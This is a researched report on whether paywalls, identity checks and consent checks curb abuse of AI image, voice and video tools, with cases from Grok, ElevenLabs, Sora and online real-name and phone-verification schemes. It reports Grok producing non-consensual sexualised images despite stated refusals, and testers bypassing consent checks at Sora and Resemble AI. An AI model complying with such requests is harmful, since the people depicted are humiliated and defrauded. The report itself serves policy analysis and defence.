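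### Abuse outside the public replies

Much less is known about what people make in private, where neither the paywall nor the new block applied at first. Nine Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot with photographs of themselves and one another in clothes, telling it that the people shown had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the difference could be due to chance.

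The reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, which refused them all. The reporters did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts. The test shows that Grok would make humiliating pictures that its rivals refused, but it did not measure how often ordinary users asked for them.

Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that after the block, a reporter for The Verge got Grok to undress pictures of himself for free, including through the website without an account. AI Forensics examined two thousand user conversations with Grok in January and found that most contained nudity or sexual activity. Some was far more explicit than what Grok had posted on X.

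In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that Grok's own site still hosted sexualised deepfakes. In the same month, Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, described a report that adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Adult uses include sexual stories and pictures of invented people, so not all of them are abusive. But because so much sexual activity happens in private chats, a decline in public replies is weak evidence that people had stopped making abusive images.

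### "Monetisation of abuse" or a way to find offenders?

Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, called the paywall "the monetisation of abuse". Emma Pickering, who leads its work on technology-facilitated abuse, objected that X could now profit from the harm. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* made the same accusation and called the paywall "pretty leaky". Oregon and Virginia sued X's parent company in November 2026, and Virginia alleged that the company had seen a chance to profit from non-consensual images (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*).

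The accusation has some basis. Grok's refusal message linked to a page where users could buy a subscription, so X was at least advertising one to people who had just asked for an abusive image. No public figures show how many subscribed as a result. Someone who only wanted the picture could still make it for free in the app. Subscribers could also have Grok post it publicly under the victim's photograph, which presumably matters most to people who want to humiliate someone. From 14 January, X banned subscribers from doing this too, although some still managed it.

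CIR took the monetisation objection seriously but also argued that billing details collected through the paywall could help X trace offenders and keep banned users out. It acknowledged that customers could avoid giving identifiable billing details by paying with cryptocurrency, but thought that having to do so would still deter casual abusers.

CIR studied an hour of requests on 7 January and found that a few prolific accounts were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse. Six of the twenty most active accounts had joined X in 2025, and several others were much older. CIR collected the requests by searching for keywords, so they are not a representative sample. Fontana and colleagues later found a similar concentration with a better method, which strengthens CIR's case for pursuing repeat offenders.

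Pickering accepted that the paywall might "marginally reduce volume and improve traceability", but said this was little comfort while conviction rates for intimate image abuse remained "woefully low". An offender's location can also make conviction harder. CIR found at least a partial location for sixteen of the twenty most active accounts it identified, and only two of those sixteen appeared to be in Britain or the European Union.

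Low conviction rates are a weaker objection to using payment details to enforce bans, however, because X doesn't need a conviction to close an account. But X seems to have made little use of payment details for this purpose. The repeat requesters of February and March were paying customers who posted their requests publicly, and X could have stopped them without a court order or a police report.

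The paywall has also made Grok harder for outsiders to check. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse images online, told NBC News in April that its analysts could not look for criminal material behind the paywall and so did not know what Grok's users were making.

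## Did checks on users work for voice cloning and for video of real people?

ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, responded to abuse with a paywall three years before X did. Voice cloning takes a recording of someone speaking and produces new speech in the same voice. Fortune (2023) reported that anyone could at first use the company's tool free and anonymously. In January 2023, people used it to fake recordings of the actress Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf* and President Joe Biden announcing that he was sending US troops to Ukraine.

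On 30 January, ElevenLabs asked the public for ideas. According to Engadget's *A new AI voice tool is already being abused to make deepfake*, it was considering whether to require payment details or an ID, ask users for a sample of prompted text to show their right to the voice, or close the tool and check every request by hand. ElevenLabs chose payment, and PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities* quotes a Twitter thread in which the company blamed "free anonymous accounts" for the malicious clips and moved cloning to paid tiers. It also promised to ban accounts reported for harmful content, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023).

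The company's statement is weak evidence that payment would deter abuse, because people who make harmless clips also use free accounts when cloning costs nothing. If free accounts made 95% of all clips, and paying users were just as likely to misuse the tool, free accounts would also make about 95% of the abusive clips.

ElevenLabs also said it had always been able to "trace any generated audio clip back to a specific user". If the user was anonymous, the trace presumably ended at an email address. Payment details could connect the account to a person.

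### The Biden robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of Democrats received an automated call in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for a rival candidate, commissioned the call. Kramer said it went to 5,000 people, but ABC 17 News' *Former consultant for Dean Phillips’ campaign admits to role in fake Biden* puts the number at more than 20,000.

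Kramer confirmed to Ramer (2024) that he paid Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician, $150 to make the recording. Carpenter used ElevenLabs. The work took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. According to HuffPost, Kramer told reporters that anyone could repeat the whole operation for $500.

By then ElevenLabs had announced the end of free cloning almost a year earlier, but the price made no difference. It was 0.2% of Kramer's $500 and less than 1% of Carpenter's fee. The case shows that a charge this small does not deter someone with a modest budget and a definite purpose. It cannot show how many pranksters the paywall put off, since people who give up leave no record.

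Tracing worked better. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, analysed the audio and identified ElevenLabs as the source. Within a week of the calls, Fortune (2024) reported that ElevenLabs had traced the recording to its creator and suspended the account. But the account led only to Carpenter, who made the recording and said he had not known how Kramer would distribute it. Carpenter publicly linked Kramer to the recording by giving reporters his text messages, call logs and payment records, according to NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him to make the fake* (2024). Investigators could probably have got the same records by questioning Carpenter, but this would have been harder if Kramer had hired somebody abroad and paid in cryptocurrency.

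NBC Miami reports that Kramer received a $6 million fine, about 12,000 times what he said the operation cost. New Hampshire also prosecuted him. Impersonating a candidate carries up to a year in jail (Fortune, 2024), but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. Kramer said he had wanted to warn the public about AI, in which case he may not have minded being identified. If that was an excuse, he evidently did not expect to be found. Either way, the possibility of being traced did not prevent the call, although tracing helped to establish afterwards who had made it.

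### What ElevenLabs requires now

ElevenLabs still charges for cloning. Fora Soft, a software developer, checked the prices on 20 November 2026 and found that the free plan didn't include cloning, "instant" cloning started at $6 a month and "professional" cloning started at $22. Later that month, ElevenLabs' *ElevenCreative* page advertised a first month for $1 on at least some plans.

These prices are low compared with what a scam can earn. A grandparent told Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, about a caller who posed as their grandson and asked for $5,000 after a car accident. At $6 a month, one successful scam of that size would pay for 800 monthly subscriptions to the software.

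ElevenLabs checks consent more strictly for professional voice clones than for instant ones. Its *Instant Voice Cloning* recommends one or two minutes of clear audio and asks the user to confirm that they have the right and consent to clone the voice. A professional clone needs at least 30 minutes of audio, and the company verifies that the voice is the user's own. According to ElevenLabs' *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?*, users cannot make a professional clone of another person's voice, even with that person's agreement. The other person has to make the clone on their own account and share it.

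The stricter check therefore applies to the version that a phone scammer needs least. A scammer pretending to be a frightened grandson only has to sound like him for a minute over the phone, and a couple of minutes of audio from the grandson's social media videos may be enough to clone his voice that well.

ElevenLabs' *Safety* page lists other measures, including vetting customers when they sign up, monitoring by software and human reviewers, and blocking clones of celebrities and other high-risk voices. The block, an output safeguard, is the measure most relevant to a fake Biden recording, but it does not protect people who are not famous.

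Nobody can trace a recording to the user who made it without first working out which company's tool they used. People outside ElevenLabs can run a suspicious clip through the company's detector, which ElevenLabs has said recognises 80% of unmodified clips made with its software.

### Checking the person depicted

In 2023, ElevenLabs also considered asking users for a voice sample of prompted text. Unlike a paywall or an ID check, this tests whether the person whose voice is being cloned took part in making the clone. Companies now use several versions of this check.

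In the first, the speaker reads a random phrase aloud. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the steps for developers who build the company's voices into their own products:

1. The developer gives Speechify the speaker's name and receives a phrase that expires quickly and works only once.
2. The speaker reads the phrase aloud, and the developer sends in the recording with the voice sample.
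3. Speechify transcribes the recording and checks that the words match the phrase.
4. It also checks that the voice in the recording is the voice in the sample.

The third step guards against old recordings, since an abuser is unlikely to find one of the victim speaking a phrase that Speechify has only just issued. The fourth stops the abuser from reading the phrase in their own voice. If a recording passes both steps, the right person probably spoke recently, but that person cannot learn from a random phrase what they are agreeing to.

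A recorded consent statement deals with this by having the speaker read the agreement aloud. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, from the AI model host Hugging Face, recommends a sentence that names the cloning model and gives permission to use it, along with a sentence the speaker has never said before. It also recommends recording straight from a microphone, so that nobody can upload edited audio.

Hugging Face acknowledges that another speech generator could produce the required words. This weakness matters less than it seems, because an abuser who can do that already has a working copy of the voice. But it means a strict company can't protect anyone whose voice a careless competitor will clone.

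A live face scan serves the same purpose for video. The company uses the scan to create the person's likeness and lets them decide who may use it. The scan has to match the face that will appear in the video, whereas the selfie in an identity check has to match a passport photo.

### Consumer Reports' test

In March 2025, Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. Brookman (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, told a US Senate subcommittee that four of the six had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent. Users only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, required the customer to speak a specific phrase. Descript's check worked reasonably well, but NBC Miami reports that the researchers easily got round Resemble AI's.

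| Product | Price of a clone | Consent check | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | $5 | User's declaration | None |
| Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo | Free | User's declaration | None |
| Resemble AI | $1 | Phrase recorded live | Easily bypassed |
| Descript | Free | Recorded consent statement | Somewhat effective |

Descript was the hardest of the six to misuse against an unwilling person, even though it offered clones for free and asked only for a name and email address. ElevenLabs charged the most but took the user's word that they had permission to clone the voice. Identifying the customer and confirming the speaker's consent are separate checks. Consumer Reports recommended both, with a consent check to prevent unauthorised clones and credit card details to help trace fraudulent audio.

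The researchers chose the six products to cover a range of practices, so the results do not show what share of the market lacks barriers. They also measured how easily someone could make an unauthorised clone, not how many people did. Little research exists on how often scammers use cloned voices. The Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation by* (2026) cites an FBI figure of $893 million in losses to AI-related scams in 2025, a total that covers more than voice cloning.

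The companies may have better figures. In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED how many users they had flagged for violations, and what share they had caught before a non-consensual voice was generated. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) reports that ElevenLabs responded by describing its safeguards, while the other three did not immediately comment.

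Since the test, Speechify has stopped letting developers prove consent with only the speaker's name and email address. The change took effect on 23 September 2026. Speechify gave developers less than its usual 12 months' notice because it considered cloning without a consent check a "safety liability". Voices that customers had already cloned still work, including any cloned without permission.

### Sora's face scan

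OpenAI launched its video app, Sora, in September 2025 with a built-in consent check. Users could scan their face to create a "cameo", a likeness of themselves, and choose which friends could put it in videos. An OpenAI spokesperson told CyberScoop that the feature was opt-in, relied on "video-and-audio verification", and let people withdraw access at any time.

Time (2025) reported that Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, said it got past the safeguards against impersonation within 24 hours. The company sells a competing kind of protection, and its success does not show how often an ordinary user would get through. Still, a failed check is worse than no check in one respect, because an impostor who registers someone else's face can also decide who may use it, and the system then treats the resulting videos as consensual.

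The scan also could not cover people who had never registered. The actor Bryan Cranston, for example, appeared in Sora 2 videos he had not agreed to (The Decoder, *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*). A video model can learn a famous face from its training material and then reproduce it without anyone passing a scan. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after working with Cranston, the actors' union and talent agencies.

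By March 2026, OpenAI also let users turn uploaded photographs of family and friends into videos. Users had to declare that everyone shown had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI had therefore gone back to relying on the user's word for these videos. It limited their content more strictly than that of videos using registered likenesses, and more strictly still when the photographs showed children. OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026.

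### Which check suits which harm

A Maryland school's athletic director reportedly cloned the principal's voice to produce a recording of racist and antisemitic remarks, after the two had discussed the director's poor performance at work. Requiring the principal's consent would have blocked the cloning unless the director could defeat the consent check, whereas an ID check would have involved only the director.

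The harm from a fake nude, a scam call from a supposed grandson, or the pictures that Grok's paying subscribers made of strangers depends on using a particular person's voice or face without permission. Confirming that person's permission can therefore prevent the harm even if the user is anonymous. Verifying the user can only help to deter abusers, find them afterwards or keep them from coming back.

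When a company lets people depict only themselves, as ElevenLabs does for professional voice clones, it can establish consent with a single check that the user is the person depicted. But this restriction rules out many harmless uses, and someone who has lost the ability to speak cannot read out a verification phrase to get their old voice back.

Consent checks are no help against fraud that uses invented people. A scammer posing as a bank employee can use a synthetic voice that belongs to nobody, and a romance scammer can use an invented face. An accomplice can also consent to the use of their own voice in a scam. For these harms, a company has to rely on what it knows about the customer and on filters that detect scam content.

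People can also genuinely consent to the use of their likeness without agreeing to everything a user then makes with it. Someone might let a friend use their likeness for a birthday video, and the friend might then make a humiliating one. To address this, Sora let people continue to control their likeness after the scan. They could see and delete any video that included their registered likeness, even other users' drafts, but deleting a video from the app would not remove copies already saved elsewhere.

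## What happened when websites required real names, phone numbers or paid badges?

Websites began asking users to identify themselves long before AI companies did, and researchers have measured the results. South Korea's real-name law reduced swearing on some forums but not others, Twitter's paid badges made impersonation easier, and phone checks created a market where a fake account often costs a few cents.

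### South Korea's real-name law

The South Korean parliament passed the law after several cases of mass online abuse around 2005. In one, a woman refused to clean up after her dog on the subway, another passenger posted her photograph, and within days strangers had published her identity and details of her past.

From July 2007, large South Korean websites had to verify users' identities before letting them post. According to the Constitutional Court of Korea, which later reviewed the law, it covered 35 websites in 2007 and 153 in 2009, after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users. Most sites used credit rating agencies to check details such as users' names and resident registration numbers. Websites had to keep the verification record while the post was online and for six months afterwards. Users could still post under a nickname, which hid their identity from other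 readers, but the police could trace them through the website.

*Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho, Kim and Acquisti, 2012) compared the 60 days before the law with the 60 days after it on two political forums, a web portal's forum that used nicknames and a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names. The researchers counted posts that contained any of 34 swear words, then did the same for the summer of 2006, when the law was not yet in force.

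| Share of posts with swear words | 2007, before the law | 2007, after | 2006, first 60 days | 2006, next 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, all users | 5.2% | 3.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| – users with one post a month | 19.0% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| – users with over 15 posts a month | 2.1% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Real-name forum, all users | 4.7% | 4.7% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

Swearing on the nickname forum fell by more than a quarter, although it had risen over the same weeks of 2006. It did not change on the newspaper's forum, where users were already posting under their own names. This fits the idea that being traceable restrains people.

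But most large Korean sites already verified identities at sign-up before the law, and their existing members did not have to do anything new. Many people on the nickname forum were therefore probably as traceable in June 2007 as in August. If so, the publicity around the law may have affected their behavior more than the check itself, by reminding them that they could be traced.

Heavy and light commenters reacted differently, but the study's two measures of that difference conflict. Among people who posted more than 15 times a month, the rate of swearing halved, and this group accounted for 57% of the fall in the number of posts with swear words. The researchers also followed 199 people who had sworn in the month before the law, and 32% of them swore again in the month after it, compared with 30% of similar users in 2006. Repeat swearing fell among those who posted only once a month and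 rose among the heaviest posters. Heavy users may have sworn less often, or different people may have been posting, but the law did not make people who had sworn before more likely to stop altogether.

The regulator's own figures suggest a smaller effect. Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012) cites a Korea Communications Commission study in which malicious comments fell from 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008. The law was in force for the last five months of 2007, so this comparison may understate its effect. But there was no comparison group, so the fall could have had another cause.

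A later study found more abuse on the sites that verified users. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) examined 13,219 political comments from 26 news sites during the April 2012 election campaign, when the law was being phased out and some sites had already stopped checking identities. Insults or swear words appeared in 18.1% of comments on the five sites that still verified users and in 11.5% on the other 21. Heavy commenters wrote a larger share of the comments on the verified sites, but this explains little of the gap. With the same mix of light and heavy commenters as the other sites, the verified sites would still have had a rate of about 17%.

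This result suggests that identity checks do not strongly deter insults, but it doesn't show that the checks cause them. It covers only five sites, and those with the angriest readers may have had the most reason to keep checking identities.

Cho and Kwon found that the rate of abuse was 10.7% among people who commented through a social media account, which displayed their profile picture and a link to their page, compared with 17.0% among everyone else. These users chose to show their profiles, so they may have been more polite to begin with. Still, people may care more about what their friends will see than about a record that the police might request.

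### The breach and the court ruling

The law also left websites holding records worth stealing. In the summer of 2011, hackers took the names, phone numbers and email addresses of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea*. That was more than half the country's population, and the government soon announced plans to abolish the real-name system.

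South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the real-name law on 23 August 2012. It noted that the regulator's research had found no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts, and that Korean users had moved to foreign sites that did not have to comply. When the regulator tried to apply the law to YouTube in 2009, Google switched off uploads and comments for South Korea, and users got round this by changing their country setting.

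The judges also thought the government could achieve its aim in other ways. Police could often trace an offender through an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. If that failed because the offender had used someone else's computer, the real-name check could fail too, because the offender could use someone else's name and registration number. The court expected policing and punishing illegal posts to deter offenders more than verifying everyone in advance would, which is consistent with Nagin's review of criminal deterrence.

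Some real-name rules in the country remained in force after the ruling. The court did not strike down similar checks for election periods until 2021, in the *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*. It later voted five to four to uphold identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

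### China's rule for synthetic media

China applies a real-name rule directly to generative AI. Since January 2023, its regulations on "deep synthesis", which cover generated and altered images, audio and video, have required providers to verify users' real identities. Providers may not offer publishing services to unverified users. A phone number can be enough, because mainland phone companies must register each number to a named person.

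No published study appears to have measured whether this reduced abusive deepfakes. A before-and-after count would not settle the question, because image and voice generators were improving and spreading rapidly when the rule took effect.

Research on China's earlier real-name rules for ordinary websites gives mixed results. Li and Hui examined more than 1.9 million posts on three forums around June 2017, when a national real-name policy took effect. Piracy fell very briefly, then rose above its earlier level in the long run. Users may have been cautious at first and relaxed when nothing happened to them. But *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compared two investment sites that introduced the checks at different times, and found that information quality improved on the site that had adopted them, relative to the other site. One possible reason for the difference is that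 people who give share tips, unlike most people who upload pirated films, have a reputation to build.

### Twitter sells its badge

Twitter introduced its blue badge in 2009 to protect well-known people and organisations from impostors. To qualify, an account had to be active, notable and authentic, and its owner might have to send a photo of a driving licence. In November 2022, soon after Musk bought the company, Twitter began selling the same badge for $8 a month without requiring proof of identity, as Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Account Verification on Social Media*.

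Impostors immediately took advantage of Twitter's paid badges. One bought a badge for an account called @EliLillyandCo and announced that "insulin is now free". Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account. By then the drug company Eli Lilly had lost billions of dollars in market value, although Xiao and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell how much of the loss the tweet caused.

Twitter suspended sales within days and relaunched the subscription in December with more conditions. Accounts had to be at least 90 days old (later 30), have a confirmed phone number, and have no recent change of name or photo. Companies received gold badges and governments grey ones. The new conditions stopped pranksters from opening an account in a company's name and buying a badge the same day, but Twitter still did not check customers' identities.

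Xiao and colleagues surveyed 299 Americans in January 2023 and found that 52% thought a blue badge still required proof of identity. The new badge colours did not help much, since 80% did not know what gold meant and 87% did not know about grey.

This confusion lets an abuser buy credibility. A badge is informative if honest users can get it more easily than impostors can. The old identity check worked this way, because Eli Lilly could prove its identity and an impostor would have had to forge documents. With a paid badge, both pay the same $8, and the badge may be worth far more to a scammer who expects to earn $500 from it than to someone who posts about football.

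When a website sells a mark of trust, scammers can be more likely than honest users to buy it. In an invented example, 100 out of 10,000 accounts belong to scammers, and 60% of the scammers buy a badge but only 2% of the honest users do. The badge holders are then 60 scammers and 198 honest users, so scammers make up 23% of the accounts with badges but only 1% of all accounts.

Xiao and colleagues cite two experiments from 2019 in which a badge did not make people more likely to believe a tweet. A badge is therefore probably most useful for impersonating a particular company or celebrity, where the victim only has to believe that the account is genuine.

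### What badge holders post

Xiao and colleagues also recorded which of 2.85 million accounts gained or lost badges after the change. Accounts that posted conservative political content, praised Musk or promoted cryptocurrencies were more likely than others to gain one. The researchers saw the cryptocurrency result as a sign that some buyers were exploiting users' misunderstanding, although promoting a cryptocurrency is not necessarily fraud.

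*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter before it became X, found that right-leaning accounts tended to post more agitating content than others, especially if they had a paid badge. Business accounts posted less of it, perhaps to protect their brands. *In Bad Faith* (2026) examined replies to popular posts by news organisations and governments on X, and classed 81.3% of verified users' replies as bad-faith, compared with 68.3% of all replies. A company that treats payment as a safeguard assumes that people who pay behave better than others. These studies show that they don't, though neither shows that buying a badge changed anyone's behaviour.

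X also gives badge holders more prominence. In the same study, replies from verified users appeared in 33rd place on average, and those from other users in 60th. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found explicit boosts for paying accounts in the company's published code from 2023. X's 2025 ranking model still takes verification into account, but how heavily can't be determined from the code. In *Renting credibility* (2026), a post for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti consider this preferential ranking more dangerous than the badge itself.

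In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, one of which concerned its paid "verified" badge. The Commission objected that anyone can pay for the status without a meaningful check, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026) reports that the Commission concluded this exposed users to scams and impersonation. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that Musk is trying to overturn the fine with the US government's support. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its transparency duties and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*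 (2026).

### The market for phone-verified accounts

Phone checks raise the price of an account. In their 2014 study of Google accounts, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues reported that a thousand phone-verified accounts cost between $85 and $500 on the black market. A thousand Mail.ru or Yahoo accounts, which were enough to pass an email check, cost $5 or $8.

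Enforcement further raised the cost of a working account. Google disabled 68% of the first 2,217 accounts within a month of purchase. At that rate, a buyer who paid 10 cents per account would have spent about 31 cents for each one that survived.

The sellers' cheapest method exploited a weakness in one service to get past a check at another. They solved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, to get a free internet phone number. They used that number to claim five forwarding numbers from Google Voice, then registered five Google accounts with each. Solving one puzzle therefore gave them 25 "phone-verified" accounts. This method accounted for 60–80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January.

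In January, Google blocked these free numbers and allowed only one account for each of the other internet numbers it knew about. Prices returned to their earlier level, but accounts were still for sale, and the researchers bought another 2,478 in April. The carrier behind 80% of the earlier numbers supplied only 12% of the new ones, and sellers had found some internet phone services that the researchers had not seen before. The higher price led sellers to look for new sources. The researchers did not measure other customers' purchases, so it is unknown whether the higher price also led spammers to buy fewer accounts.

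Since then the market has spread far beyond Google. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of phone verification codes for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The University of Cambridge published average prices for the year to July 2025.

| Platform | Average price of a verification |
|---|---|
| Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |
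| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Amazon | $0.12 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |

Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial". One reason is that a vendor can use the same SIM card for hundreds of platforms. Sales of codes for popular services cover the price of the card, and almost everything the vendor earns from other platforms is profit.

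Prices differ much more between countries. The average code cost $3.24 with an Australian number and $0.08 with a Russian one. Strict SIM rules in Australia or Japan do little to protect a platform that also accepts Russian numbers, because a fake account registered in one country can usually operate in another, so an abuser can buy the cheapest number the platform accepts.

Telegram and WhatsApp are partial exceptions because contacts can see an account's phone number and therefore its country. Anyone who wants to pass as a local voter on these apps needs a local number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. They attribute the rise to extra demand from influence campaigns, which were evidently willing to pay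 the usual prices.

Governments can restrict the supply of phone numbers from their own countries. After Russia banned third-party account registrations, vendors stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025, but vendors operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. In April 2025 Britain became the first European country to outlaw SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards to supply such numbers, but the law had not taken effect when Cambridge published its findings that December.

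Fake accounts remain easy to buy and use. In a 2025 experiment, NATO's centre for strategic communications paid for fake engagement on seven large platforms. More than 30,000 fake accounts delivered over 100,000 interactions with limited detection, according to Small Wars Journal.

### From public posts to private generation

An AI company that relies on phone checks faces the same market, but abusers need far fewer accounts to generate material than to spread it. An influence campaign with 1,000 invented voters needs 1,000 social media accounts, so a $1 rise in the price of a phone number adds $1,000 to its costs. The campaign can write all their posts with one chatbot account, so the same rise adds only $1 to the cost of generating them, unless the AI company keeps banning its accounts.

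As with paid badges, a customer's willingness to pay for an AI tool shows how much they value it, but they may value it because they intend to abuse it. Paying for the tool mostly does not make the customer look more credible, since a picture or voice recording carries no badge to show that its maker paid. X is an exception because its subscribers get Grok's image tool and a badge together. A harasser who subscribes can use the tool to humiliate someone and have their replies appear near the top of the victim's thread.

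The largest difference is that forum posts are public, while most AI generation happens in private. In South Korea, the target of an insult or any other reader could see the post and report it, and the website already had the author's name. A victim of a fake nude usually learns of it only if the user shares it, and may never find out which company's tool produced it. Until the user shares it, only the company can notice the misuse. But unlike a forum, the company receives the request before the image exists and can refuse it.

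Someone using an image generator alone also has no audience to be embarrassed in front of, so an AI company would have to rely on the fear of a ban or the police. The Korean commenters with visible profiles were more restrained, and *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) found that showing where accounts were based made the deceptive ones less active. But both measures work by telling other people something about the user.

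The Korean studies also counted rude words, many of them probably typed in a moment of anger about politics. A modest fall in swearing is weak evidence of how identity checks would affect people who plan a scam or spend an evening making fake nudes of a colleague.

The Constitutional Court's objections do not all apply to AI companies either. The court criticised a law that made people identify themselves to post anything on most major websites, whereas an AI company can limit its identity check to a single risky feature, such as editing photographs of real people.

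## Do abusers move to other tools?

When a company closes a tool to people who won't pay or identify themselves, some of them find another tool and some give up. Criminologists have studied the same problem offline, where displacement of crime to other places, times or methods is common but rarely complete. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder to commit in a particular setting, such as better locks. Of the 574 observations of possible side effects in those evaluations, 26% showed displacement and 27% showed that crime also fell where the measure did not apply. When crime did move, the amount that moved was on average smaller than the amount prevented.

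These percentages are only a rough guide because, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, many of the evaluations had designs too weak to support confident conclusions, and most could not compare the crime displaced with the crime prevented. But later reviews reached similar conclusions. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues concluded in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (2011) that displacement was "far from inevitable" when police concentrated on small areas. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviewed 43 studies of larger areas and found that displacement was uncommon there too.

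Offline crime may be a poor guide to how many abusers switch to other AI tools, because switching is much easier online. The closest online case researchers have measured is age checks on pornography sites.

### Age checks on pornography sites

Since January 2023, 25 US states have passed laws that require pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone in most of these states. The next two largest, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Blocked visitors could therefore switch to a rival or use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else.

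*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) used Google search data to compare states that had passed an age-verification law with a "synthetic control", a mix of states without such a law, weighted to match earlier search patterns. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main complying site were down 51%, while searches for the main non-complying site were up 48.1% and searches for VPNs 23.6%.

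The two percentages have different bases, so their similar size doesn't mean that nearly everyone moved. If the complying site started with 1,000 searches and its rival with 400, the first would lose 510 and the second would gain only 192. Google publishes relative search interest, not the number of searches, so we can't tell from the data how many people switched.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses records from about 550,000 US internet users who had installed software that logged their browsing, even through a VPN. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular pornography sites.

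| What happened after the restrictions | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never complied | 50 |
| Stayed on complying sites, mostly through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from complying to non-complying sites | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

Of the 100 hours, the restrictions could affect only the 50 spent on complying sites. Those sites lost 20 hours, or 40% of their activity, and half of the lost hours moved elsewhere. The net-reduction formula therefore gives a reduction of 20% of those sites' original 50 hours, but only 10% of all 100 hours.

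For every hour of use that moved to a rival site, three stayed on the original sites. For an AI company, the equivalent of a VPN might be a borrowed account, a cheap phone number or a free way to reach the same image tool. A company that blames rivals for continuing abuse may be overlooking people who got past its own check.

Almost all the displaced hours went to XVideos and XNXX. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to the more than 200,000 smaller sites they tracked. This suggests that displacement depends mainly on whether a few well-known alternatives stay open. The estimates cover only adults and roughly the first two months after a block, and they exclude private browsing.

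Britain introduced age checks for pornography in July 2025. By December, visits from Britain to pornography sites had fallen by a third, according to MLex's *UK visits to porn sites fall by a third* (2025). Pornhub reported a 77% fall in British visitors, but a security researcher said in the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in* that some of these visitors were still coming through VPNs, which made them appear to be abroad. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that some sites without checks had gained visitors, and that almost half of the pornography services children visited had no age checks.

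Even so, the checks seem to have stopped some casual visitors. Ofcom found that 8% of children online tried to reach pornography, and half of those reached only sites with checks. YouthLink Scotland's *Age Checks Helping Make Online Experiences Safer for UK Children* reports that 87% of the children's visits lasted under 30 seconds. A short visit may mean that a child gave up or that they went straight on to try another site.

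### The nudifier market

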